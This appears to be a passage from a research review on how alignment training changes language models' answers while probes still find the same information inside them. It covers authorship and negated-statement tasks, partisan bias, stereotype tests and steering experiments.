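The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative d′ means the judgments tend to be reversed. For the answers, the score depends on the probability the model gives "AI" relative to "human", so a constant bias toward "human" doesn't lower it.

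The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it. Alignment training made these answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average and reducing it in 14 of 18 comparisons. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 with the same plain prompt.

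On a second task, alignment training had the opposite effect. The models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The table shows d′, which can't exceed 4.54 in this test.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers after SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
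| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

In every base model, a probe could tell whether nearly every statement was true, yet four of the six models answered poorly. Apertus usually favoured the wrong answer. Alignment training corrected the poor answering in all four, although the figures for the Gemma base models are less certain because those models rarely answered "True" or "False".

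For Apertus and OLMo 2, the repair and most of the decline on authorship happened during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock searched their fine-tuning data for an explanation. The OLMo 2 data included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

Laubrock tested whether the training examples determine the direction of the change by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chat messages, correct labels lowered d′ to −0.58, because some properties that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. Probes still separated the human and AI chat messages almost as well as in the base model.

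Laubrock also swapped hidden states between the base and fine-tuned versions to find where they differed. From the middle layers onwards, they differed in the states for the words after the text or statement, such as the question and the answer cue. But training also changed the representations themselves, not just how models used them. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the negated statement into the base model transferred 82 percent of the repair. These results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis.

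These are factual judgments, so they apply to balanced answers only by analogy. A question about compulsory voting has no answer labelled correct, and Laubrock didn't measure whether answers included both sides. Still, the results show that fine-tuning can greatly change how a model answers while a probe finds the same information inside it, and that whether the change is an improvement depends partly on the fine-tuning examples. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's stance mostly moved towards the most common one in the fine-tuning data.

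For some behaviours, the decisive stage may be one other than supervised fine-tuning. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tracked a direction for valence, or how positive or negative a state is, through the training of OLMo 2 32B. The direction hardly changed after pre-training, but its effect on the model's choices grew much stronger during DPO.

### Whether a balanced model should keep partisan knowledge

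Tam treats the remaining partisan structure as a weakness, because anything that activates it strongly enough could make the model produce one-sided text again. One possible trigger is the model's representation of the user's politics, which may build up during a conversation. This could explain the personalised slant discussed earlier, but neither of Tam's experiments tested it with real conversations.

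A model can't describe both sides fairly without information about them. To write a balanced answer about compulsory voting, it has to associate supporters with the argument from civic duty and opponents with the argument from liberty. It needs the same information to detect that a question is loaded, or to write a good essay for whichever side a user requests. Recognising a political subject doesn't determine how a model answers. In four models in *How Alignment Routes*, probes detected politically sensitive prompts with 93.8 to 99.0 percent accuracy, yet one model produced propaganda in 94 percent of its answers and another answered accurately 88 percent of the time.

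Losing such information can make bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on racial stereotypes. Alignment training reduced biased answers from 49.6 to 8.13 percent when the researchers asked directly whether the model agreed with a stereotype. But biased answers rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent when they asked the model to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Random matching would give 50 percent.

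Sun and colleagues found a likely reason for the biased answers inside a smaller version of the model. The base model represented "black" and "white" in these word tasks as possibly about race, while the aligned model represented them mainly as colours. They suggest that this is why the aligned model's safeguards didn't activate. When they inserted hidden states from a prompt plainly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The experiment tested race rather than party, and matching words is very different from writing a balanced answer, but it shows that less information about a sensitive property doesn't guarantee fairer output.

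Removing partisan information might not produce balance either. When Tam removed the partisan component from the aligned model's hidden states, the answer about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the one about Medicare for All still called the policy "a step back for patient care". Other directions may contain some of the same information, or later layers may reconstruct it. Somebody with access to the parameters could also still train the model on one-sided answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiment, such training eliminated nearly all neutral answers on abortion.

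The partisan information that remains in the model is a problem only if it easily makes the answers one-sided. To measure how easily this happens, researchers could fit a partisan direction in both the base and aligned versions of a model, give them the same prompts in the same format, and steer each with increasing strength until its answers become one-sided. If the aligned version needed much stronger steering, its balance would be robust in this respect, even though a probe could still tell the parties apart.
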